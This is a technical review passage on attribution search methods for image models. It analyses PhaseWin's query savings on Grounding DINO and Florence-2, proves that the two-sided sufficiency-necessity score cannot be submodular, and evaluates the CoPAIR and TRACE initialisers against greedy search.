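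The paper calls these images "ranking-unstable", but it identifies them by how badly PhaseWin did, not by an independent measure of instability. Removing the images on which a method loses most will always make it look better, especially if the images on which it wins most stay in. The figure shows that PhaseWin sometimes falls far behind, but not that it is nearly equivalent to greedy search on a type of image identifiable in advance.

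Gu and colleagues attribute the three most extreme failures to the division of the image, not to the search. Small superpixels had split the evidence into fragments whose individual gains were misleading. Greedy search recovered the important fragments by rescoring everything, while PhaseWin postponed or missed them. Using fewer, larger regions brought PhaseWin close to greedy search again. But greedy search found a much better ordering even with the small superpixels, so its extra queries did help on these images. In later work, Gu and colleagues cite the fragmentation as a reason to start the search from a better first set of regions.

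### Grounding DINO and Florence-2

PhaseWin's savings were largest on Grounding DINO, the detector that finds objects described in text. These are the results for correctly detected objects, where RefCOCO asks the detector to locate an object from a phrase and LVIS tests rare categories:

| Dataset and regions | Greedy queries | PhaseWin queries | Greedy insertion | PhaseWin insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
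| MS COCO, 50 | 2,548.8 | 536.8 | 0.5195 | 0.4785 |
| MS COCO, 100 | 10,100 | 2,853.4 | 0.5459 | 0.5141 |
| RefCOCO, 50 | 2,290.6 | 630.1 | 0.7278 | 0.7013 |
| RefCOCO, 100 | 10,100 | 3,382.5 | 0.7419 | 0.7377 |
| LVIS rare, 50 | 2,544.6 | 465.9 | 0.3411 | 0.3071 |
| LVIS rare, 100 | 10,100 | 2,726.8 | 0.3695 | 0.3363 |

According to the conference paper's abstract, PhaseWin achieves over 95% of greedy search's faithfulness with 20% of the computation. With 50 regions, it used about a fifth as many queries as greedy search on MS COCO and LVIS, but kept 92% and 90% of the insertion score, respectively. It exceeded 95% only on RefCOCO, where it used more than a quarter of the queries.

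Using fewer regions is again a strong alternative. On MS COCO and LVIS, plain greedy search with 50 regions had better insertion and deletion scores than PhaseWin with 100, and it used fewer queries. On RefCOCO, PhaseWin with 100 regions scored about 0.01 higher on insertion than greedy search with 50, but it used about 1,100 more queries.

The extended paper gives speed-ups of up to 29 times for Grounding DINO. The 29-fold figure compares PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100, for rare objects that the detector missed, and the insertion score fell from 0.1155 to 0.0787 in that comparison. Halving the number of regions alone accounts for a factor of about four. With 100 regions for both methods, the speed-up was 6.7 times.

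PhaseWin sometimes scored slightly higher than greedy search. With 100 regions, it scored 0.2156 against 0.2102 on MS COCO objects that the detector had missed, using about a fifth of the queries. When the detector had located the wrong object in RefCOCO, it scored 0.5047 against 0.4981. Gu and colleagues credit the step that postpones some promising regions, which can steer the search away from a poor early choice. Because the scores are averages over many images, these small gains cannot be explained by PhaseWin copying greedy search with occasional errors.

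PhaseWin reduced queries only slightly on Florence-2, the model that writes out box coordinates as text. The number of queries fell 14% on MS COCO, from 2,548 to 2,184, and 8% on RefCOCO, from 2,548 to 2,349. Quality hardly changed, with insertion going from 0.7678 to 0.7615 on MS COCO and from 0.8301 to 0.8312 on RefCOCO.

Gu and colleagues attribute the small savings to synergy between regions. Florence-2 often responds only when several regions are visible together, so a region's gain tends to grow during the search. Stored gains then don't reliably predict which region will help next, and the search has to keep scanning. PhaseWin users therefore can't know the saving on a new model in advance, but it is likely to be smallest where regions interact most.

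### Is the cost linear in the number of regions?

Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the cost of greedy search, but Gu and colleagues claim that it only about doubles PhaseWin's. The extended paper proves that the number of sets it scores is at most of the order of

(q + 1) · n · (f(ω) + 1),

where n is the number of regions, ω the size of the window and f(ω) the number of rechecks per pass through the window. Depending on how the search chooses regions to recheck, f(ω) is either ω or log ω. The number q counts *semantic blocks*, groups of regions in which the first visible member supplies nearly all of the group's value.

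In the carriage photograph, the two wheels might form one block and the horse and harness another. If any region from a block not yet represented always adds more than any region from a block already represented, every anchor comes from a new block. The search then has at most about q + 1 phases, each with one scan of at most n regions and a limited number of rechecks. Gu and colleagues also derive a guarantee on the quality of the ranking under further assumptions about the score.

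The bound on the number of queries grows linearly with n only if q and ω stay fixed. Cutting the wheels into smaller pieces adds regions but not necessarily blocks. However, q may also grow if the smaller pieces let the model respond separately to spokes, lamps and reins. If q grows in proportion to n, the bound becomes quadratic. The experiments measure the number of queries but not the number of blocks in real photographs.

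The bound describes how the number of model queries grows, but it does not guarantee fewer queries than greedy search at ordinary sizes. With 64 regions, a window of 16, f(ω) = ω and a single block, the expression equals 2,176, which exceeds the 2,080 sets that greedy search scores.

The main detection results appear inconsistent with linear growth in the number of queries. When the number of regions on MS COCO doubled from 50 to 100, PhaseWin's queries rose from 536.8 to 2,853.4, a factor of 5.3. Across all eight Grounding DINO comparisons, including the failed detections, the factor ranged from 4.3 to 5.9, so PhaseWin's query count grew faster than greedy search's.

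In these comparisons, the window also grew from 16 regions to 32, and the threshold τ for ending a phase fell from 0.025 to 0.01. With f(ω) = ω and q fixed, doubling both the regions and the window makes the bound grow 3.9-fold, while doubling the regions alone would only double it. The results therefore do not refute the theorem, but they do show how many queries users would need with the settings Gu and colleagues chose for each number of regions.

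A separate test in the extended paper keeps the window at 16 and the threshold at 0.025, again on correctly detected MS COCO objects:

| Regions | Greedy queries | PhaseWin queries | PhaseWin queries per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,548.8 | 536.8 | 10.7 |
| 64 | 4,132.7 | 706.5 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,192.7 | 11.9 |

Doubling the number of regions multiplied PhaseWin's queries by 2.2, which is close to linear. This is the best evidence for linear growth, though it covers only one detector, one dataset and three sizes, and includes only query counts. The insertion score of 0.5141 for 100 regions comes from the run with 2,853 queries, not the one with 1,193. In another experiment, with 50 regions, insertion improved as the window size and stopping threshold allowed more queries, so the run with fewer queries probably produced a worse ranking, and linear growth in queries at constant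 faithfulness remains untested.

Gu and colleagues also infer from the caption results that the number of queries PhaseWin needs depends on how many features the model uses, not on how many regions the image has. Greedy search took 2,932 queries in one run and 4,169 in the other, while PhaseWin took about 1,400 in both. A greedy ranking of n regions takes n(n + 1) queries, so the images had about 54 regions on average in the first run and 64 in the second. But the first run explained the 7B model and the second the 3B model. If PhaseWin needs more queries for the larger model on the same regions, that could have offset the effect of the extra regions in the second run. Running one model with both divisions of the image would show whether the number of regions matters.

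Query counts for full rankings are the wrong comparison for a short explanation, which needs only the first few regions. Plain greedy search finds the first six of 64 regions in 738 queries, about half the number PhaseWin used to rank all 64. PhaseWin can also stop after six regions. It would need as few as 138 queries if a single phase supplied all six, but it would save almost nothing over greedy search if each region required a new scan. The published query counts are for full rankings, so they do not show where a typical caption falls between these extremes.

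## Why the usual guarantee for greedy search does not apply, June 2026

The classical theorem guarantees that plain greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score if the score is monotone and submodular. When the theorem does not apply, it is unknown how close the search comes to the best possible set. In the conference paper on PhaseWin, Gu and colleagues treated the two-sided score as "approximately monotone submodular" and used the theorem to derive a guarantee of nearly 63% for their faster search too. In the extended paper of June 2026, they prove that the two-sided score cannot be submodular except in a trivial case.

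### Complementary sets share a fixed total

Let V be the set of all regions and G(S) the probability of the target word when only the regions in S are visible. The extended paper defines the two-sided score as

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S).

The version used so far has 1 in place of G(V). G(V) is constant for a given photograph, so the two versions rank all sets identically.

Now add the score of a set to the score of its complement, which contains all the other regions:

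F(S) + F(V∖S) = [G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S)] + [G(V∖S) + G(V) − G(S)] = 2G(V).

The terms G(S) and G(V∖S) cancel, so the scores of S and V∖S add up to the same total for every S. With 1 in place of G(V), that total is 2. In the carriage table, the cab scores 0.95 and the horse and wheels together score 1.05. The horse scores 0.40, and the cab and wheels together score 1.60.

The same cancellation happens in Visual Precision Search and in EAGLE, where the total for n tokens is 2n.

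### The proof

The proof uses a second, equivalent way of writing submodularity. For any two sets A and B,

F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A∪B) + F(A∩B).

This inequality expresses diminishing returns. Adding the regions that are in A but not in B to the overlap A∩B gives A, and adding them to the larger set B gives A∪B. Under diminishing returns, the first addition must raise the score at least as much as the second, so F(A) − F(A∩B) ≥ F(A∪B) − F(B), which rearranges to the line above.

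Suppose F is submodular, and let C be the fixed total F(V) + F(∅).

1. The inequality holds for every pair of sets, so it also holds for the complements of A and B. The regions outside A or outside B are those outside A∩B, and the regions outside both are those outside A∪B. This gives

   F(V∖A) + F(V∖B) ≥ F(V∖(A∩B)) + F(V∖(A∪B)).

2. The score of any complement is C minus the score of the set itself, so

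   [C − F(A)] + [C − F(B)] ≥ [C − F(A∩B)] + [C − F(A∪B)].

3. Both sides contain 2C, which cancels. Multiplying by −1 reverses the inequality:

   F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A∪B) + F(A∩B).

The last line is the definition of a *supermodular* score, in which a region adds at least as much to a larger set as to any smaller set inside it. So if F is submodular, it is also supermodular, and the two sides must be equal. Such a score is called *modular*, meaning that each region has a fixed value and the score of a set is F(∅) plus the sum of its regions' values.

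In the latest LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues split a region's gain in the two-sided score into the rise in the response when the region joins the selected set and the fall when it leaves the rest of the image. If the region is chosen first, these are the effect of showing it alone and the effect of hiding it from the full image. If it is chosen last, they are the same two effects in the opposite order, so its gain is the same. If a region's gain could only shrink as more regions were selected, it would therefore have to stay constant.

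On the carriage photograph, the horse's gain is 0.20 when it is added first, 0.45 when it is added second, after either the cab or the wheels, and 0.20 when it is added last.

If the score were modular, a search would be unnecessary. Scoring each of the 64 regions once, with 128 queries in total, and sorting them by score would give the best set of every size. Greedy search would reach 100% of the best score, so the 63% guarantee would hold but be of no use.

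The proof requires equal weights on sufficiency and necessity, so it does not directly cover LiMA, which weights the corresponding terms 20 to 5 and adds two others. However, comparing the same pair of regions in two complementary contexts shows that a 20-to-5 mixture of those two terms can be submodular only if the response G is itself submodular.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a LiMA search to train classifiers to rely on the same parts of a photograph after it is flipped or rotated. The paper describes the search as inspired by submodular optimisation and claims no formal guarantee for it, although it calls its training objective the "Submodular Ranking Loss".

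### Redundancy and synergy in the token probability

A search could drop the necessity term and maximise the token probability G alone. The proof would then no longer apply, but G is not generally submodular either. The original carriage table contains both kinds of interaction:

- *Redundancy.* The cab raises the probability of "carriage" by 0.50 on a blank canvas, from 0.10 to 0.60. With the horse and wheels already visible, it adds only 0.25, from 0.65 to 0.90.
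- *Synergy.* The horse adds 0.10 on a blank canvas, from 0.10 to 0.20. With the wheels visible, it adds 0.35, from 0.30 to 0.65.

If a model's score shows both redundancy and synergy, it is neither submodular nor supermodular, because submodularity rules out synergy and supermodularity rules out redundancy.

The interaction between regions i and j, when the regions in S are already visible, is

I_G(i, j | S) = G(S∪{i, j}) − G(S∪{i}) − G(S∪{j}) + G(S).

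A positive value means synergy and a negative value means redundancy. Gu and colleagues show that the two-sided score has the interaction

I_F(i, j | S) = I_G(i, j | S) − I_G(i, j | the regions outside S, i and j).

For the cab and the horse, I_G is zero on a blank canvas and −0.25 when the wheels are visible, so I_F is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 on a blank canvas and −0.25 with the wheels visible. On the blank canvas, the necessity term turns redundancy in the probability into synergy in the two-sided score. Every synergy in the two-sided score has a redundancy of the same size in the complementary context, so the score cannot be supermodular either, unless it is modular.

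Bassan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for formal explanations. The scores for explanations of a single prediction (local explanations) are not monotone, submodular or supermodular, whereas those for explanations of a model's overall behaviour (global explanations) are monotone. The global scores are also submodular for contrastive features, those whose change can alter the prediction, but supermodular for sufficient features, which is the opposite of what the greedy guarantee needs. Explaining one word about one photograph is a local problem, so the global results do not help.

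### Rising gains along a greedy ranking

A greedy run also provides a test for submodularity that needs no extra queries. Suppose the search picks region a at one step and region b at the next. If the score is submodular, b's gain at the second step is no larger than its gain would have been at the first. That earlier gain was no larger than a's, because the search picked a first. So if the score is submodular, the gains never increase from one step to the next, and a single increase proves that it is not.

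A rising gain is stronger evidence of synergy than a large jump. Chen and colleagues caution that the jumps they counted in LiMA's response curves could come from regions with strong individual effects. In an exact greedy ranking, such a region would have come earlier, so a gain larger than the one before it must depend partly on the regions already visible.

The test can rule out submodularity but cannot confirm it. On the carriage photograph, the two-sided score is not submodular, yet its successive gains are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.20. They shrink at every step because the greedy ranking never tests the horse in second place.

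Gu and colleagues plot response curves from greedy search for Grounding DINO and Florence-2 on the same sample. The Grounding DINO curve is roughly concave, with a few local exceptions. It rises steeply and then flattens, and redundancy produces this shape. The Florence-2 curve is strongly convex. It stays low at first and rises faster as more of the image appears, which suggests synergy.

However, the plots are not an exact version of the test. The search maximises the two-sided score, whereas an insertion curve shows the response G, so the gains in G can rise along the ranking even when G is submodular. Suppose G is a submodular response in which the cab always adds 0.3 and either of two wheels adds 0.5, but the second wheel adds nothing. The cab gains 0.6 in the two-sided score, because showing it adds 0.3 and hiding it removes 0.3. Each wheel gains only 0.5, because hiding one wheel has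 no effect while the other is visible. The search therefore picks the cab first and a wheel second, and the gains in G rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The slope of the curve also depends on the size of each region as well as its gain, because the horizontal axis is the percentage of the image revealed.

The convex Florence-2 curve is probably not typical either. A convex curve lies below the straight line joining its ends, so the area under it is at most the average of its first and last values. Greedy search had an average insertion AUC of 0.768 for Florence-2 on MS COCO. If all the curves were convex and ended no higher than 1, they would have to start above 0.53 on average. That is unlikely, because the deletion AUC of 0.055 implies that the response was close to zero once the important regions were removed. Most curves must therefore rise early and then level off. They may still bend upwards over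 the first few regions, so synergy could still explain why PhaseWin saved so few queries on Florence-2.

The conference version incorrectly claimed that, for a submodular score, the cumulative area under the response curve is concave whatever order the regions are added in. But the cumulative area curves upwards whenever the response is rising, and gains need not shrink if a weak region is added before a strong one. The extended paper corrects both errors by testing the response itself, with regions added in greedy order.

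### A guarantee based on blocks of regions

In place of submodularity over individual regions, Gu and colleagues assume that the image has q semantic blocks, the groups in which the first visible member supplies most of the value. For a set of regions X, let B(X) be the blocks with at least one region in X. After subtracting the empty set's score, the two-sided score must have the form

F(X) = Φ(B(X)) + R(X).

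Here Φ is the block term, which depends only on which blocks are represented, and R is the residual. The guarantee then rests on these assumptions:

1. F is monotone, and Φ is monotone and submodular over blocks. Once the wheels and horse are represented, for example, adding the cab's block helps no more than it would have earlier.
2. Each region adds between 0 and ε to the residual. For the query bound, ε must also be smaller than the smallest gain in Φ from any new block.
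3. PhaseWin does not discard every region of a block before that block is represented.
4. The search score follows the response closely enough, in the sense that λ₁G(X) + b₁ ≤ F(X) ≤ λ₂G(X) + b₂ for some constants.

If S_k contains the first k regions that PhaseWin selects and O_k is the best set of that size, the theorem says

F(S_k) ≥ C_k · [F(O_k) − kε],

where

C_k = [1 − (1 − κ(1 + kρ)/k)^k] / (1 + kρ).

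Each selected region is guaranteed to have at least a fraction κ of the best available gain, and ρ is the threshold for discarding regions. Plain greedy search always takes the best region and discards none, so κ = 1 and ρ = 0, which gives the classical factor of 67% for six regions. With the thresholds from the PhaseWin example, 60% and 2.5%, κ is at most 0.6. The factor is then at most 45% for six regions and 33% for fifty. It approaches 63% only when the thresholds are much stricter.

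Combining this with the fourth assumption gives a bound on the response itself:

G(S_k) ≥ (C_k λ₁/λ₂) · G(best set of k) + (C_k b₁ − C_k kε − b₂)/λ₂.

Monotonicity is doubtful because EAGLE usually found a masked image that made the word more likely than the full image did. In those cases, the two-sided score must fall at some point as regions are added, unless the regions outside the best prefix support the word noticeably better than a blank image does.

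### Why the search score must follow the response

The search maximises F, but the user wants regions with a high response G. Gu and colleagues give an example in which F contains no information about G.

Arrange n regions in a row, and let G(X) be the number of neighbouring pairs in which exactly one region is visible. This response is submodular. It does not change if we swap the visible and hidden regions, so G(V∖X) = G(X). When everything is visible, no pair has exactly one visible region, so G(V) = 0. Therefore

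F(X) = G(X) + 0 − G(X) = 0

for every set. Every ordering looks equally good to the search, and it may return the regions from left to right. Each prefix is then an unbroken run with a single boundary, so G never exceeds 1. Showing every second region instead gives n − 1. With 64 regions, the best prefix from left to right scores 1 and the best set scores 63. The average response along the ranking is about 1, compared with 31 if the odd-numbered regions come first.

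No vision model behaves like this, since the complete picture gives no response here. The example shows only that a guarantee for F need not constrain G. The fourth assumption does not fully solve the problem, because some constants satisfy it for any two scores with finite ranges. It holds even in this example, with λ₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, but the guarantee then reduces to G being at least zero. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how tight the constants are, and the experiments do not measure them.

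### The fixed total conflicts with the block structure

The block assumptions also conflict with the identity behind the non-submodularity theorem. Gu and colleagues do not mention this conflict, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

Suppose every block has at least two regions. Let X contain one region from each block. The remaining regions, V∖X, then also include at least one from each block, so both sets receive the full block term Φ(all). With the empty set's score subtracted, the scores of X and V∖X must add up to F(V):

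[Φ(all) + R(X)] + [Φ(all) + R(V∖X)] = Φ(all) + R(V).

Rearranging gives

R(V) = Φ(all) + R(X) + R(V∖X) ≥ Φ(all).

The total residual is therefore at least as large as the entire block term, although the theory treats it as a small correction. In the carriage example, one wheel and the horse should together score nearly as much as the whole picture, and so should the other wheel and the harness. But these two scores must add up to the whole picture's score, so they cannot both be close to it.

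The necessity term causes the conflict. Suppose either of two wheels is enough for the model to write "carriage". Showing one wheel gives full sufficiency, but hiding it has no effect while the other remains visible. Selecting the first wheel therefore raises the two-sided score F through sufficiency, and selecting the second raises F by the same amount through necessity, even though the second wheel adds nothing to the response.

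The same reasoning applies to any single block with more than one region. When a region from that block comes first, it adds a new block, so its gain is at least the smallest block gain. When it comes last, its block is already represented, so its gain is at most ε. The two gains must be equal, so ε is at least the smallest block gain, but the second assumption requires ε to be smaller. For the two-sided score, all the assumptions can therefore hold only if every block contains only one region.

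That undermines the proof that the number of queries is linear, because the bound becomes quadratic when there are as many blocks as regions. The near-linear query counts measured on MS COCO are still valid, but this theorem does not explain them. The score also becomes nearly modular. A region's gain in Φ can be at most ε smaller when the region is added last than when it is added first, because the gain in R has to offset the decrease. Including the variation in R, a region's total gain can vary by at most 2ε between contexts.

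The quality bound does not itself require ε to be smaller than the block gains, so it can still hold with larger blocks, but it becomes weak. The residuals of all n regions add up to at most nε, and R(V) is at least half of F(V), so subtracting nε for the full set removes at least half of the score. For a smaller set, if every block has two or more members, ε must be at least the gain of the best single region. The bound is then positive only if the best set of k regions scores more than k times the best single region, which requires enough synergy between regions to outweigh the diminishing returns on which the guarantee is built.

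In the carriage example, the best single region, the cab, gains 0.75, and the best pair gains 1.40. If the cab shared a block with another region, ε would be at least 0.75, and the term in brackets would be at most 1.40 − 1.50 = −0.10. The guaranteed minimum score would then be negative, which is useless here.

### What can explain the good scores

Greedy search can still find good explanations without a guarantee. Gu and colleagues attribute its success to how well it suits the test. Insertion AUC is higher when the response rises early, and greedy search takes the largest available gain at each step. This can explain why it beats heatmap methods that never test combinations of regions. But the resulting ranking may not be close to the best one, because a smaller first gain may lead to larger gains later.

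The two-sided score may also make the search easier. Gu and colleagues suggest that the necessity term compensates for interactions between regions, and the formula for I_F supports this in one case. Suppose each region has its own effect on the response, and each visible pair adds a bonus or penalty that does not depend on the other regions. The two interactions in the formula are then equal and cancel, so I_F is zero for every pair. This makes the two-sided score modular, and greedy search maximises it exactly. Each region's gain is twice its Shapley value, so the search ranks regions by their average contribution. The gain also includes interactions with regions that the search has not selected yet, which may be why adding the necessity term slightly improved insertion for Visual Precision Search and EAGLE. The benefit disappears when the interaction between two regions depends on a third.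 For example, the synergy between the horse and wheels disappears once the cab is visible.

The block theory could still apply to a search that maximises sufficiency alone. Such a search uses the response itself as its score. That score has no fixed total for complementary sets, so two wheels can be redundant without breaking the assumptions. For EAGLE, this search did nearly as well on insertion but worse on deletion. A guarantee would also require a monotone response and small residuals. The published experiments report average scores and query counts, but do not measure the size of the residuals for any model.

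## Whether greedy choices miss better combinations, July 2026 onwards

Without a guarantee, finding out whether greedy search misses better sets of regions requires comparing it with searches that choose several regions at once. Greedy search can miss a set for different reasons, so two small examples help to interpret these comparisons.

Each example has three regions, and the probabilities are again invented. A is the most sufficient single region, while B and C have little effect separately but a large effect together.

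| Regions | Case 1: probability | Case 1: two-sided score | Case 2: probability | Case 2: two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| A, C | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| B, C | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| all three | 0.97 | – | 0.95 | – |

In case 1, a greedy search that maximises sufficiency alone takes A first and ends with a pair that gives 0.50. It never drops A, so it cannot reach the pair B and C, which gives 0.95. The two-sided score prevents this error because hiding A leaves B and C visible and the probability stays at 0.95, so A has almost no necessity. The two-sided search therefore starts with B or C and then adds the other.

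In case 2, the two-sided search also starts with A and ends with a pair that gives 0.55, although B and C would give 0.90. This choice is still correct by the search's own score, which is 1.45 for A and B and 1.40 for B and C. B and C score lower because hiding them leaves A, which still gives 0.50.

With three regions, a two-sided greedy search always finds the best pair by its own score. The scores of a set and its complement always add up to the same total, so the best pair is the one that leaves out the region with the lowest score on its own. Greedy search picks the highest-scoring region first and then adds the better of the other two, so it leaves out the lowest-scoring region.

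Four regions are enough for it to fail. In this example, adding a region never lowers the probability:

| Set | Probability when shown | Probability when hidden | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| B (or C) | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A with B (or C) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| B, C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.60 |

The search picks A and then B or C, which scores 1.35, and misses the pair B and C, which scores 1.60. So when another method finds a more sufficient set than two-sided greedy search does, either the greedy search missed a higher-scoring set, as here, or a less sufficient set scored higher, as in case 2.

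### A good ordering may not contain the best mask

Case 2 also shows that maximizing insertion AUC is a different goal from finding the most sufficient pair. The ordering A, B, C gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95, which average 0.667. Starting with B and C, the most sufficient pair, gives 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, which average 0.650. No ordering of these regions has a higher insertion AUC than A, B, C, so the best ordering does not start with the most sufficient pair. These averages use the insertion AUC formula from Gu and colleagues' analysis of PhaseWin; the trapezoid rule used earlier lowers both values by the same amount.

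The first ordering may be a reasonable choice for ranking all the regions of the image, but someone who wants to know which two regions support the word should get B and C.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu and colleagues argue that many uses need only a small set of regions, and they treat the top-k mask as a result in its own right. They also expect a better mask to improve a full ranking that starts with it. This holds in case 1 but not in case 2. In case 1, starting with B and C raises the average to 0.707, from 0.623 with sufficiency-only greedy search.

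A beam search of width two, like those used on classifiers, would find B and C in both cases if it maximised sufficiency. Gu and colleagues instead developed two methods that test larger sets from the start.

### CoPAIR tests pairs of coarse groups

CoPAIR (Coarse Pairwise Attribution Initializer with Release) builds on the finding that small superpixels had split the evidence in PhaseWin's worst failures. It first looks for evidence among larger pieces of the image, then returns to the small regions:

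1. It groups the n regions by position into about 2√n coarse groups. With 64 regions this gives 16 groups of about four regions each.
2. It measures the sufficiency of each group alone and keeps the best 14.
3. It measures every pair of those 14 groups.
4. It selects the best pair, unless the best single group has a sufficiency of at least 0.1 and the pair would add less than 0.05. If the selected groups still score below 0.1, it can add one more.
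5. It ranks the small regions inside the selected groups greedily, keeps the shortest prefix that reaches 80% of the groups' joint score, and releases the rest.

The kept prefix becomes the start of the ranking. Greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks all the other regions, including the released ones.

Testing the groups and pairs takes 16 + 91 = 107 queries. Gu and colleagues report an average of 142 queries, including the remaining steps, for Qwen2.5-VL 3B on one dataset. Testing all pairs of the 64 original regions would take 2,016 queries.

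If each letter in the three-region examples stood for a coarse group, CoPAIR would find B and C in both cases. It relies on single groups and pairs accounting for most of the sufficiency, so it can miss evidence that needs three distant parts of the image. The groups also depend only on position, so one might contain both a carriage wheel and a distracting piece of shop awning, which could lower the group's score enough to hide the wheel's value. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that coarse groups mix useful regions with redundant ones and background, so they recommend CoPAIR as a starting point for a ranking and use a separate method to find compact masks.

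### TRACE samples whole masks

That method, TRACE (Top-k Region Attribution via Cross-Entropy), searches directly among sets of exactly k regions. With 64 regions there are about 4.4 billion sets of eight. TRACE tests up to 160 of them, using each round's results to choose which sets to try next. It adapts the cross-entropy method, a general optimisation technique based on repeated sampling, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1999.

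TRACE gives each region i a weight parameter θ_i, which starts at zero. Each round then has four steps:

1. *Sample.* To make a mask, TRACE adds fresh random noise to every θ_i and takes the k regions with the highest totals. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing regions one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to exp(θ_i). It makes 32 masks this way. In the first round, every set of k regions is equally likely.
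2. *Score.* It measures the sufficiency of each mask, which takes one query, and remembers the best mask so far. If a mask comes up again, TRACE reuses the stored score.
3. *Select.* It takes the seven best masks of the round, the *elite*, and calculates the fraction p_i of them that contain region i.
4. *Update.* It moves p_i slightly towards the fraction expected by chance,

   q_i = 0.95 p_i + 0.05 k/n,

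   and then adjusts the parameter:

   θ_i ← 0.3 θ_i + 0.7 ln(q_i / (1 − q_i)).

After five rounds, TRACE returns the best mask it has tested. Gu and colleagues set k to eight for classifiers and ten for vision-language models. They use the same masks to correct hallucinated answers.

Suppose k is eight and the cab appears in five of the seven elite masks in the first round. Then q_i is 0.685, and θ_i rises to 0.54. For a region that appears in none of the seven, q_i is 0.006 and θ_i falls to −3.55. At each draw in the second round, the cab is about 60 times as likely to be picked as that region.

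These large adjustments concentrate the search quickly, but they also make it sensitive to chance. A random mask of eight regions has a one-in-eight chance of containing any given region, so about 39% of regions would be missing from seven random masks by chance. A missing region's probability of appearing in a mask then falls from 12.5% to roughly 2%. The 5% smoothing keeps the region available, but with only four rounds left, TRACE may not try it again in a useful combination.

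Sampling whole sets helps most when the evidence consists of two regions that work only together. The chance that at least one of 160 random eight-region masks contains a particular pair is 89%. The chance falls to 19% for three particular regions and to under 2% for four. TRACE can improve on these odds if masks with only some of the needed regions score better than others. If the score doesn't rise until all four are visible, the elite masks can't guide the search until a sampled mask happens to contain all four.

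The 160 queries are well below the 968 that greedy search needs to choose eight regions with the two-sided score, or the 484 it needs with sufficiency alone. Gu and colleagues report that a TRACE mask takes 15.8 seconds on average with Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 22.3 seconds with LLaVA-1.5 7B. For a full ranking, TRACE orders its mask, releases regions by CoPAIR's 80% rule, and passes the result to greedy search or PhaseWin.

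### Gains over greedy search

On correctly classified ImageNet photographs, starting greedy search from a TRACE mask raised insertion AUC for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.8431 to 0.8679. On misclassified images, insertion AUC rose from 0.7237 to 0.7527 when the target was the wrong label the model had chosen. When the target was the correct label, the highest probability that any prefix reached, averaged over the images, rose from 0.8009 to 0.8190. Starting from the mask also took slightly fewer queries, because greedy search had fewer regions left to rank.

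The vision-language tests used POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object appears in a photograph, and RePOPE, a version with corrected labels. On RePOPE, the target was the corrected answer. The table covers correctly classified images for the classifiers, and its first row comes from a separate experiment on 100 images:

| Test | Greedy insertion | CoPAIR + greedy insertion | TRACE + greedy insertion | Greedy deletion | TRACE + greedy deletion |
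|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 100 images | 0.8386 | 0.8652 | 0.8718 | 0.1081 | 0.1197 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 0.6677 | 0.7038 | 0.6852 | 0.0462 | 0.0718 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8407 | 0.8394 | 0.8478 | 0.1301 | 0.1420 |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.9305 | 0.9347 | 0.9353 | 0.3707 | 0.3674 |
| POPE, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.9152 | 0.9161 | 0.9165 | 0.4841 | 0.4693 |
| RePOPE, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.8055 | 0.8028 | 0.8045 | 0.1284 | 0.1322 |
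| RePOPE, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.7683 | 0.7779 | 0.7859 | 0.1603 | 0.1589 |

TRACE improved insertion in six of the seven rows and did slightly worse on RePOPE with Qwen. The gains on POPE are very small, partly because greedy search already scored above 0.91. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so differences of a few thousandths deserve little weight.

CoPAIR did best on the ResNet version of CLIP. Gu and colleagues suggest that this model responds to broader areas of the image, which would suit coarse groups. On this model, CoPAIR followed by PhaseWin scored 0.6688 on insertion, about the same as plain greedy search, using 1,670 queries instead of 4,080. PhaseWin alone scored 0.5691. CoPAIR with PhaseWin did worse than greedy search on deletion, where lower scores are better, with 0.0783 compared to 0.0462.

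A better starting set therefore recovered the insertion score that PhaseWin had lost on this model. This supports the diagnosis that PhaseWin's early choices caused the loss, but CoPAIR addresses both two-region interactions and fragmented superpixels, so either could explain the recovery.

### The score changed along with the search

Both new methods choose their starting regions by sufficiency alone. The paper does not state which score its greedy baseline maximises, but the query count implies that it was the two-sided score. Greedy search used about 4,100 queries per image, as expected for 64 regions at two queries per set, whereas sufficiency alone would have needed about 2,080. The comparison therefore changes both the search and the score that determines the first regions.

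The deletion results on classifiers fit this explanation. Deletion AUC, where lower is better, rose for all three models, and by more than half on the ResNet version of CLIP. Including redundant regions doesn't help a search for sufficiency alone, but the prediction survives deletion until those regions are removed too.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) illustrates the same effect with SEAMS, a method that optimises soft masks for sufficiency. When a photograph contains several objects of the same kind, methods that measure how each part of the image affects the output highlight all of them. A sufficient mask may highlight only some, and the paper attributes this difference to the objective rather than to poor localisation.

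Larger TRACE masks can include some of the redundant regions. On the ResNet version of CLIP, raising k from 8 to 20 lowered deletion AUC from 0.0720 to 0.0580 on 500 correctly classified images, while insertion hardly changed. This narrowed the gap to greedy search but did not close it.

The change of score probably does not fully explain the insertion gains, though. In the ablations of Visual Precision Search and EAGLE, greedy search scored slightly lower on insertion when it optimized only sufficiency than when it used both terms. Those experiments used other models and tasks, so a sufficiency-only greedy baseline on the same images would be a better control.

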